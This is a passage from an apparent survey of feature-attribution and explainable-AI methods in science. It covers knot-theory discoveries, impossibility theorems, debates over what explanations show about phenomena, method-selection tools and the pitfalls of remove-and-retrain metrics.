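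The first test also uses a different cutoff for each model: the core must be among the top seven features for the random forest, but among the top three fragments for the RGCN. A molecule may have few fragments, and if it has five, a random ranking puts the core in the top three 60% of the time. Each model also has its own explanation method, so a difference in results could come from the model or the method.

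The second test addresses a weakness of explanations that always credit the same core. Both members of a pair contain the core, so the core alone can't explain why only one of them is active. But half of the test's score for the core's behaviour rises when the change in the core's score varies more from pair to pair, and random noise would also produce such variation. The definition of a cliff is also loose. Onawole and colleagues call a compound active if 64 µg/mL or less stops the bacteria. Laboratories usually test concentrations that double at each step, so two compounds needing 64 and 128 µg/mL would count as a cliff. That one-step difference is often within the assay's error. Requiring a tenfold difference would make the pairs more convincing.

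The sign test can reject correct explanations. About 67% of the compounds in the data are active, so the random forest's average prediction should be near 0.67. If it predicts 0.60 for a compound, the Shapley values sum to the difference from that average, about −0.07. But 0.60 counts as active, so the test requires a positive sign and can reject the explanation.

The fourth test is the most useful addition, because chemists should be wary of a substructure that only one of five equally good models relies on. However, its scale is strict. It measures overlap in the same way as the chest X-ray study, so two top-three lists with two fragments in common score only 0.5 (two shared fragments out of four distinct ones), and any score below 0.7 counts as poor in the framework.

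Proszewska and colleagues also plan to add activity cliffs to B-XAIC. Anyone testing explanations on these cliffs should first check whether the model predicts them. Moving a fluorine atom to another position on a ring can change a drug's activity but usually leaves the counts of functional groups the same, so a random forest trained on those counts would make the same prediction for both molecules. No explanation of that model could show why their activity differs.

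## From an explained model to a claim about the world

A chemist can use an assay to test a hypothesis drawn from an explanation. In mathematics, proof is a stronger check because it covers every case. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used attributions from a neural network to find a new theorem about knots.

### A theorem about knots

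In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same no matter how one bends or stretches the knot without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is an integer. Others come from geometry. The space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, and the volume of that space is one such invariant. Mathematicians knew of hardly any links between the two kinds.

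Davies and colleagues computed both kinds of invariant for millions of knots and trained a small fully connected network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric ones. It was right for 78% of the test knots, against 25% by chance, and was never off by more than 2. To find out which inputs mattered, they calculated a score for each input $i$,

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

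where $L$ is the network's loss on knot $x$ and $\mathcal{X}$ is the dataset. This is a gradient map of the error, averaged over all knots without regard to sign. Three inputs stood out, and a new network that received only those three was about as accurate.

The three inputs describe a tube around the knot. If one cuts the tube's surface along a short loop around the strand (the meridian) and a long loop along the knot (the longitude), it flattens into a parallelogram. Its sides are a complex number $\mu$ for the meridian and a real number $\lambda$ for the longitude. The mathematicians combined $\lambda$ with the real and imaginary parts of $\mu$ into a new quantity, the natural slope:

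$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}.$$

The slope is 0 for a rectangle and grows in size as the parallelogram leans. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%, and the signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give these two examples:

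| Knot | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 0.9 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −9.3 | −8 |

A knot's signature is always even. Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives the correct signature for the stevedore knot but is off by 2 for the other knot.

The first conjecture was that the gap between slope and signature grows at most in proportion to the volume:

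$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2,$$

where $\sigma(K)$ is the signature and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Several large datasets supported it. The team then built about 36,000 unusual knots specifically to break it, and some of them did.

The proof paper explains why. Take three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and give them $q$ full twists. Apart from a bounded error, the slope changes by $-9q$ and twice the signature by $-8q$. The gap therefore grows by about 1 with every twist, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The corrected version, which the mathematicians proved, is

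$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

The injectivity radius $\text{inj}(K)$ is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed loop, as it does after many twists. It is rarely small in ordinary knots, which is why the problem had not appeared in the datasets. The radius also had one of the next-highest gradient scores, so the attribution helped somewhat with the correction too.

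### Why a simple gradient was enough

The mathematicians needed the gradients only to produce a shortlist of inputs, which they then checked by training a network on those inputs. A wrong shortlist would have wasted their time, but it would not have led to a false theorem, because the proof does not refer to any network. A more faithful attribution method would therefore have added little.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies a distinction from the philosophy of science to this case. The network belongs to the context of discovery, where people look for promising ideas, and the proof to the context of justification, where they establish whether an idea is true. Duede adds that the gradients only saved computing time, since a search through combinations of inputs could have found the same three inputs. With 12 inputs, there are only 220 sets of three to try.

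The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, doubts that the project needed a neural network. The data had millions of examples with about a dozen inputs each, and a simple formula related just three of those inputs to the signature. Davis argues that conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, would have suited the problem better than a network with 200,000 parameters. People also had to find the formula themselves after the network showed that the three inputs predict the signature.

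This is probably right, but the simplest statistics might have failed. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite $\text{Re}(\mu)$, but the same $\lambda$. In a dataset that contains both versions of each knot, $\lambda$ is uncorrelated with the signature, so a researcher who screened inputs by correlation would have discarded it. A method that allows for interactions, such as a random forest, would probably have kept it, though Davis did not run the comparison.

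Attribution contributed more to the other project in Davies and colleagues' paper. That project concerned a 40-year-old conjecture about a polynomial defined for each pair of rearrangements of $N$ items. The conjecture says that the polynomial depends only on the shape of a graph connecting the two rearrangements. These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to inspect. The team trained a graph network to predict the polynomial and kept the nodes with the highest gradients. Among these nodes, edges that swap the first or last item with another were unexpectedly common, although the network had never received the edge labels. The pattern held over ten retrainings. The mathematicians used it to find a way of splitting the graph into two parts, from which they proved a formula for the polynomial. The full conjecture remained open at the time because the formula needs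 one particular split, and they had no way to find it from the unlabelled graph. Davis agrees that ordinary statistics would not have been enough here.

In these projects, people made and proved every conjecture, but AI systems now prove theorems themselves.

### What reliability and faithfulness leave out

Outside mathematics, scientists cannot settle a question with a proof, and they often depend on a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even together, reliability and faithfulness never justify a claim about how a phenomenon works, however much researchers improve them. Reliability measures how well the model's predictions match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model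 reaches its predictions in the same way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

One of Oh and Jin's three cases comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues, in which networks detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The heat maps were faithful to the networks, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance, which exposed the fault. The heat maps had highlighted markers and cloudy lungs in the same way, so researchers needed knowledge of radiology and of the images' sources to tell which was a sign of disease.

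Suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital the researchers can reach. A network that detects the disease and one that detects the posture then make identical predictions on all available data, so validation can't distinguish them, however many of these hospitals it includes. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would be enough to tell the two networks apart. Researchers could create such a case by editing an image, or look for a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both approaches require some prior knowledge of the disease or the hospital.

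A heat map might distinguish the two networks when validation cannot, because one network responds to the lungs and the other to the shoulders. Oh and Jin don't mention this benefit of explanations. However, the map doesn't show that the shoulders are the wrong region for a network to rely on.

The last case is a model that is right on every input. Suppose a machine drops one ball into a box on the first day, two on the second, and so on. One scientist has a model that computes $n(n+1)/2$, which is the correct total for every day $n$. A faithful explanation of this model would describe a multiplication and a division, but the machine only adds. A second scientist has a model that adds the balls up day by day. Both scientists have perfect predictions and a faithful explanation, so if the second one believes that the machine adds, the belief is true only by luck.

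This argument is convincing for claims about a network's inner workings, such as its circuits, but less so for attributions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values depend only on the function a model computes, so they are the same for both models of the box. If a model also gave the right answer for every input an experimenter could set, its attributions would correctly describe how the outcome depends on those inputs. Oh and Jin count what would happen under changed conditions as part of a phenomenon's structure, so their conclusion seems too broad here. In practice, though, no model is tested on every input, and being almost right on the observed ones isn't enough, because the model's derivatives can still be wrong, as they were for the Lorenz-63 system.

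Oh and Jin argue that if researchers build known causes into the network to avoid this problem, they supply the structure themselves and the explanation only repeats it. The network can also still get wrong anything the constraint doesn't specify. For example, a climate network that must conserve energy can still move heat by the wrong route.

### Actual mechanisms and candidate hypotheses

Oh and Jin distinguish claims about how a phenomenon actually works, such as "this motif opens the DNA by attracting GATA1", from claims about how it possibly works, such as "this motif may be what opens the DNA". The second kind is a candidate hypothesis. A reliable model and a faithful explanation can support only this second kind of claim, and only if the hypothesis also fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from a system that scientists already understand, or can be tested.

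This last condition is easy to meet, because almost any highlighted motif can be tested. The argument therefore allows biologists to test whatever a network highlights in the laboratory, but not to report the result as a mechanism before they have done so. Oh and Jin leave open what counts as good corroboration, which is the harder question for a working scientist.

This conclusion is close to earlier recommendations. *Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) says researchers should test hypotheses from AI models like any other scientific hypothesis. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) argues that explanations can help scientists understand real phenomena, provided they are part of a research process and make testable claims. Oh and Jin add a reason why scientists will still need those tests even with better models and explanation methods.

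### Understanding without transparency

Sullivan (2022) argues that learning from a model depends less on how opaque it is than on how much evidence connects it to the phenomenon. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, people who only mildly prefer neighbours like themselves end up in a sharply divided city. A researcher can learn from this model without knowing how it was programmed, but needs evidence about how people really choose their homes. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares machine-learning models to such toy models, which can be useful without resembling what they describe.

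Boge and Mosig object that evidence alone is not enough. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, is closely tied to a large amount of good data. Biologists have learned a great deal from it about which shapes proteins have, but not why a protein folds into its shape. Boge and Mosig think explanation methods are needed to find out why.

Sullivan differs from Oh and Jin mainly in emphasis. According to Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Sullivan holds that models give only possible explanations until researchers have reduced the link uncertainty. Oh and Jin agree and draw on Sullivan's work for this point. Sullivan stresses that an opaque model can lead to understanding once researchers have the evidence, while Oh and Jin stress that the evidence must come from outside the model and its explanation.

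Juan Durán's reliabilism starts from the idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. People reasonably trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. Similarly, if a network has usually been right about which compounds kill bacteria, a chemist has good reason to believe its next prediction. Oh and Jin agree about predictions and object only to using that record to support a claim about mechanism. Duede is stricter and holds that past accuracy usually doesn't meet a discipline's standards when the network's output is itself the finding.

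When nobody knows why a remedy works, its record can justify trusting it but can't show which changes would ruin it. The history of scurvy, which Boge and Mosig recount, is an example. The British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, and the lemons worked. But for more than a century afterwards the remedy sometimes failed, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. These failures made sense only after chemists had identified vitamin C.

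A reliabilist could extend the idea from predictions to explanations. Suppose biologists had tested 100 motifs identified with the same network and attribution method and found that 80 controlled a gene. They would then have good reason to expect the next motif to do so, without comparing the network's workings with the cell's. This record would support a causal claim, although the 100 experiments are the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin require.

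### Estimating a property of the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, draw conclusions about a phenomenon without asking whether the model works the same way. They accept that a network's weights correspond to nothing in the phenomenon, but the network as a whole approximates a specific function. If training minimises the squared error, that function is the best possible predictor, the average outcome for each input, $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. Researchers can therefore use a good network to estimate any quantity they could calculate from $m$.

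In their example, a researcher wants to know how pupils' mathematics grades $Y$ vary with their Portuguese grades $X_p$. The network uses many other facts about each pupil too, so the researcher averages its predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big].$$

The answer has two sources of error. The network $\hat m$ differs from $m$ (model error), and the researcher averages over a finite number of pupils (estimation error). Freiesleben and colleagues estimate both by repeating the calculation on resampled data and draw a 95% confidence band around the curve. The band is narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from model error, which an explanation of a single network would not reveal.

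They also require the calculation to be continuous, meaning that a small difference between the network and the best predictor makes only a small difference to the answer. An average over pupils meets this requirement, but a gradient map does not, because small errors in the predictions can come with large errors in the slopes. This is a general reason to distrust gradients as estimates of anything in the world unless, as with the knots, they will be checked in some other way.

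The confidence band depends on a strong, untestable assumption that the learning algorithm would find the best predictor on average over many training sets. Suppose mathematics grades rise by 1 point for each point in Portuguese, but the algorithm tends to shrink effects and estimates 0.8 on average. Resampling will then produce a band around 0.8, which may be narrow enough to exclude the true value of 1. The method is also hard to apply to images, since few scientific questions are about single pixels.

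Freiesleben and colleagues are mostly discussing different claims from Oh and Jin, whose argument concerns causes and mechanisms. In the posture example, "Posture predicts the diagnosis at these hospitals" is a true statement about association, and a suitable calculation on the network would estimate how strong the association is. Freiesleben and colleagues also say that their estimates are not causal without further assumptions, so their curve does not show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a pupil's mathematics.

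The one real conflict is over whether a faithful description of a reliable model can, without outside knowledge, tell us about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin hold that it describes only an instrument. Freiesleben and colleagues have the better argument, because an association in the data is already a fact about the phenomenon, and they specify when a description of the model estimates that association. But their argument requires representative data and an unbiased algorithm, and neither high accuracy nor a faithful explanation guarantees these.

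### The trade-off

An explanation can be right about the model and misleading about the phenomenon. Let $\phi^{\text{model}}$ be the correct scores for the model, and $\phi^{\text{world}}$ the scores that the same calculation would give for the real system. For any explanation $\phi$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert \phi - \phi^{\text{model}} \rVert + \lVert \phi - \phi^{\text{world}} \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \phi^{\text{model}} - \phi^{\text{world}} \rVert.$$

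The two errors on the left add up to at least the distance between the model and the world. Suppose a diagnosis really depends only on the lungs, so the scores for lungs and marker should be $(1, 0)$, but a network relies on them as $(0.4, 0.6)$. The distance between the two, measured as the sum of the absolute differences, is 1.2.

| Explanation (lungs, marker) | Error about the network | Error about the disease |
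|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 1.2 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous, because a radiologist would be happy with the explanation even though it hides why the network will fail at the next hospital. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, for example if researchers try several attribution methods and keep the one whose maps look most sensible, or mask everything outside the lungs before showing the map.

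Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, instead recommends that scientists investigate when the data a network relies on differ from what experts consider important, since the difference may point to new knowledge. It may equally point to a spurious correlation, which Mengaldo warns can lead scientists to pursue the wrong explanation. A method that removes unfamiliar parts of an explanation map to fit what experts already believe therefore makes both discoveries and errors harder to find.

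The inequality applies only when both sets of scores measure the same quantity. Even when the model is perfect, a score can mislead a reader who takes it to measure something else. For instance, when variables are correlated, a reader may take an interventional score of zero to mean that a feature is unrelated to the outcome. In that case, the remedy is to calculate a second quantity without changing the first.

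### When one explanation can serve both aims

The trade-off disappears when the quantity in question is the same in the model and in the world. To achieve this, a researcher has to change the model rather than the explanation. If the X-ray network relies on markers, a researcher can train it on positive and negative images from the same hospitals. The markers then no longer help it predict the label, and a faithful map should highlight the lungs. Penalising the network for a high score on the markers is riskier. Such a penalty removed the census model's interventional score for sex but left its predictions almost unchanged.

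Freiesleben and colleagues describe the two aims as opposite attitudes to a model, with an auditor checking it sceptically against what people already know and a scientist trusting it in order to learn something new. They recommend several rounds of auditing and improvement before anyone draws conclusions about the world. This order makes sense because the faithful map that exposes a marker is also the one a scientist would want to read once the marker is gone. But auditing removes only the errors that somebody recognises, so an unknown confounder like posture could remain.

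Some experiments on a model help both to explain its predictions and to support scientific discovery. Boge and Mosig describe how particle physicists statistically removed a physical quantity from their data and checked how well a network could still separate signal from background. Its performance collapsed, so the network had been using that information, and the information was useful for the task. The experiment did not show how the network had computed the quantity, but the physicists did not need to know that for their purpose.

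Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a causal claim requires further conditions: an input's effect on an accurate model's prediction is also its effect in the world if the inputs do not influence one another, have no common causes, and do cause the outcome. Observed data rarely meet these conditions, but an experimenter can create them. If biologists synthesise DNA with every base chosen at random and measure its activity in cells, the bases are independent of one another, and differences in sequence cause the differences in activity. If a network learns this relation accurately, the effect it predicts for a mutation both describes the network faithfully and estimates the mutation's causal effect in those cells. A network trained on natural genomes may predict just as well, but evolution has arranged the bases there, so one motif's score may partly reflect the effect of another motif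 that usually occurs with it.

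## Rules and tools for choosing a method

A biologist who wants to know what a mutation does to a network's prediction can run the network on the mutated sequence. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring the effect from attribution scores instead, as many people do, can be no better than guessing when the scores come from Integrated Gradients or Shapley values.

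### What the impossibility theorem covers

The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, such as whether a higher income would raise this applicant's score or whether the watermark on this X-ray affects the diagnosis. The theorem covers every method that is complete (its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output) and linear. A method is linear here if, for a model without interactions between features, it scores each feature as if that feature's term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

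The theorem has two conditions. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true when the baseline is a black image or a training set. Second, for any model in the class of possible models, the class must include others that match it near the input and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

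Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let the rule's specificity be its lowest probability of being right over all models that rise, and its sensitivity the same for all models that fall. The theorem is that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip, which ignores the model, already reaches 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Take the input $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, so that completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B is $f(x) = 3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $f(x) = 2 - x$ after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both get a score of 1, but raising $x$ slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradients at the input, 1 for A and −1 for B, show this difference correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small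 enough changes in a feature, the gradient always reveals whether the model is sensitive to it, though it may not reflect how the model behaves further away.

The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and asking such questions about changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were close to chance in almost every test. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image result matters less because each feature was a single pixel, and few users ask about one pixel.

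The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's claim that it proves no attribution method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. Integrated Gradients still correctly divides up the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. The theorem applies when, for example, a rejected borrower uses those same scores to decide what to change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Retraining can shift a model's reliance from one correlated feature to another, as with the Lasso's genes. A faithful ranking has to follow that shift, so it can't be stable. Leaving such features unranked avoids this conflict, and suits a biologist drawing up a list of genes to test.

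### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, also conclude that no method is best in general. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear model $g$ to the network $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$, either in their outputs or in their slopes. The methods differ mainly in which changes they consider.

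| Method | Changes over which the linear model has to fit |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | tiny random changes to all features |
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous data) | larger random changes to all features |
| Integrated Gradients | moves along the line between the input and a zero baseline |
| Input times gradient | moves along the same line, very close to the input |
| Occlusion | switching single features |
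| LIME and KernelSHAP | switching many combinations of features, weighted differently |

No straight line matches $f(x) = x^2$ exactly between 0 and 2. The tangent at 0 fits almost perfectly near 0 but is off by 4 at $x = 2$, and the tangent at 2 is off by 4 at $x = 0$. The best compromise, the line with the smallest maximum error, is still off by ½ at some points. Han and colleagues prove more generally that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as large as that of the best compromise. Choosing the best method therefore requires specifying which changes to the input matter.

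Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should return the model's weights. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$, a gradient map returns 2, while Integrated Gradients returns 6. They therefore recommend gradient maps, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data. But 6 is the feature's contribution relative to zero, so the rule favours slopes only because it defines the weights as the right answer. They found none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, although in silico mutagenesis can already be used for DNA.

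*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations reveal nothing about an arbitrary model beyond its prediction, but become informative if the user can assume the model is simple or robust. In the example with models A and B, a user who knew the model was a straight line could rule out B and conclude from the score of 1 that the output rises.

### Asking the model directly

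The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a range $\delta$, a user can change it at random $n$ times and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. If it does change by $\varepsilon$ or more somewhere in the range, they prove that a test of this kind detects this with probability

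$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raises a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect with a probability of $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$. For ten features that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the same task takes roughly 20,000 runs. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and users rarely know $L$ for a large network.

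Direct tests therefore suit questions about a few features, or about a group that changes as a unit. Attributions can still help users decide which of several thousand features to test, as long as they don't treat a low score as proof that a feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers made this mistake, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The researchers could have tested this directly by removing those criteria and recalculating the benefit.

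### Tools for choosing and reporting

Even experienced users often choose methods for practical reasons. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

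*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) presents AutoXAI, software that takes a dataset, a model and the user's needs and constraints, and recommends the explanation method and settings that do best on specified evaluation metrics. Silva's *Visual Analytics for Guiding Feature Attribution Method Selection* leaves the decision to a person, who compares methods in interactive charts. In a study, ten participants reported that the charts gave them enough grounds to pick a method or a shortlist for an expert. Silva recommends checking first that explanations are faithful, then that they are robust, and finally that people find them useful. How to resolve conflicts between two metrics at the same stage is still an open problem.

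Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, consider a user who has a doubt in ordinary words but must give the software the name of a technique. The selection problem arises when the user picks a technique that would not resolve the doubt. They propose that a language model read the question and pass it to a suitable technique. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses among four techniques for medical images. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) had already matched questions with techniques, for example "Why?" with feature scores and "How to be that?" with counterfactuals, which are changes to the input that would produce a different result.

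Vlases and Morrison have not tested their system on users, and they acknowledge that researchers still need to find out how unreliable users' own choices are. The system also stops too early, because even if a heat map is the right response to "Why this diagnosis?", someone still has to choose the baseline and decide whether the scores should measure slopes or contributions. The most useful part of their proposal is probably that the system should ask about the user's goal before choosing, because the same words can express different doubts.

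Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting an attribution. It has ten items:

1. the model and the exact output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed
3. the baseline
4. the value function or perturbations
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. the axioms that the method satisfies
7. approximation error and random seeds
8. a randomisation test
9. measures of faithfulness and stability
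10. known failures that may apply

Under the tenth item, their credit model example reports that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so interventional Shapley values may understate the joint effect of the two. Completing the first item would have exposed the gap in the benchmark of eleven vision methods, which never specified how CLIP's image vector became a class score. But no item requires a study to state what the reader wants to know, so a study could complete the whole list and still use Integrated Gradients to advise borrowers on what to change.

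*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes similar documentation for metrics. Each card records what a metric is supposed to measure, its assumptions, the evidence for it, when it fails, and how a method could score well without explaining anything better. The paper fills in a card for the deletion score and warns that a method can score well by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural. It calls such a score "high", although a lower deletion score is normally better. The template should add a field for whether higher or lower scores are better.

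| Proposal | Input | Output | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoXAI | dataset, model, needs and constraints | a method and its settings | whether the metrics fit the question |
| Silva's library | tabular data, a model, several methods | charts for comparing the methods | the final choice |
| Vlases and Morrison's system | a question in ordinary words | a type of explanation | baseline, value function and checks |
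| Reporting checklist | an attribution study | a record of its assumptions | whether the method suits the purpose |
| Evaluation card | a metric | a record of its meaning and weaknesses | whether to rely on it |

### Can the metrics support a choice?

AutoXAI can only be as good as its metrics. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Most faithfulness tests remove features, which creates off-manifold inputs, and then measure how much the model's output degrades.

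Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on, not because information was lost.

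Their remove-and-retrain test, ROAR, builds on this result. For each attribution method, it removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains networks from scratch and measures their accuracy. A good method should cause a large drop in accuracy. Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, while SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of noisy gradient maps, did far better.

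But retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a network uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is an exact copy of it. A faithful attribution marks $x_1$, but removing $x_1$ doesn't lower a retrained network's accuracy, because the network can use $x_2$ instead. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed. ROAR therefore measures how much information the inputs contain more than how much the original network relies on them, so it suits scientists better than auditors.

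Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another problem with ROAR. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice depends on any model, yet by ROAR's measure the rectangle looks like a much better explanation. They then blurred ordinary attribution maps or spread out their peaks. These changes use only the map, so they can't add information about the network, but they improved the ROAR score in 150 of 162 comparisons. They also improved the score in 154 of 162 comparisons on ROAD, the newer metric that fills removed pixels with plausible values.

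Filling in removed features more realistically reduces one problem with removal tests, but coarse maps still have an advantage. Software that tunes a method's settings to maximise a removal score may therefore just produce blurrier maps. Han and colleagues found a related bias on tabular data. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values did best when the test set features to zero, while gradient maps and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. A metric can support the choice of a method if it changes the input in the way the user is asking about, but an average of unrelated metrics has no such justification.

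### One satellite network, two users

Suppose an insurer uses a vision transformer to decide from satellite images whether drought has destroyed a farmer's crop. The policy covers only the insured field, but each image also shows the area around it. A guide based on the network and type of image, like the one from the vision benchmark, would recommend the same method to everyone, although an auditor and a scientist need different ones.

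Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, list methods in a table by who needs the explanation, but they consider four of the six types suitable for auditors, so the table hardly narrows an auditor's choice. A precise question narrows it much further. For example, an auditor might ask whether the decision would change if the neighbouring fields looked different. The output to explain is then the score for "destroyed" minus the score for "healthy", and the features are whole fields, roads and ponds instead of pixels.

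The auditor can answer this question without an attribution method. For 500 claims, the auditor replaces the neighbouring fields with fields from real images taken by the same satellite in the same week. To check whether the network reacts to the splicing itself, the auditor repeats the test with replacements in the same condition as the originals. If 60 decisions change in the main test and 5 in this control, about a tenth of the decisions depend on land that the policy doesn't cover.

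The auditor may also want to find problems that nobody has thought of, and an attribution is useful for this. Reasonable candidates are AttnLRP with the gamma rule, which did well on vision transformers, and occlusion of whole fields. To choose between them, the auditor trains a copy of the network on images in which most destroyed fields carry a faint stripe, and checks that removing the stripe changes the copy's predictions. The better method ranks the stripe higher. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar check for text models. The stripe provides a reference explanation for this type of network and image, though a method that finds stripes could still miss haze across the whole image. The auditor then tests each suspicious region by replacement, as before, and reports only what these tests confirm.

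The scientist wants to know what protects crops from drought. The network must first predict well in regions and years outside its training data. The scientist then trains several networks and pools their attributions over thousands of fields. Expected Gradients is a sensible choice with images of other fields from the same region and week as baselines, because the scores then describe what distinguishes a field from others in the same weather. The networks might, for example, all link rows of trees at the edge of a field with healthy crops.

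A reasonable next step is remove-and-retrain, in which the scientist masks the trees in every image and retrains the model. Fields without trees need masks of the same shape, or the masks would reveal where the trees had been. If accuracy falls more than it does with masks of the same size elsewhere in the images, the trees contain information that the rest of the image lacks.

That is still only an association, since farmers who keep trees may also irrigate more. The scientist has to measure tree cover directly and compare fields with the same soil, crop and irrigation, ideally before and after some farmers remove their trees. The auditor only needs to show that trees outside the insured field change the decision, because whether the insurer may use them doesn't depend on whether they protect crops.

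### Arguments against explaining black boxes at all

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. A short scoring table for loans, for example, has no hidden part to approximate, so nobody has to choose a baseline or a value function to see how it works.

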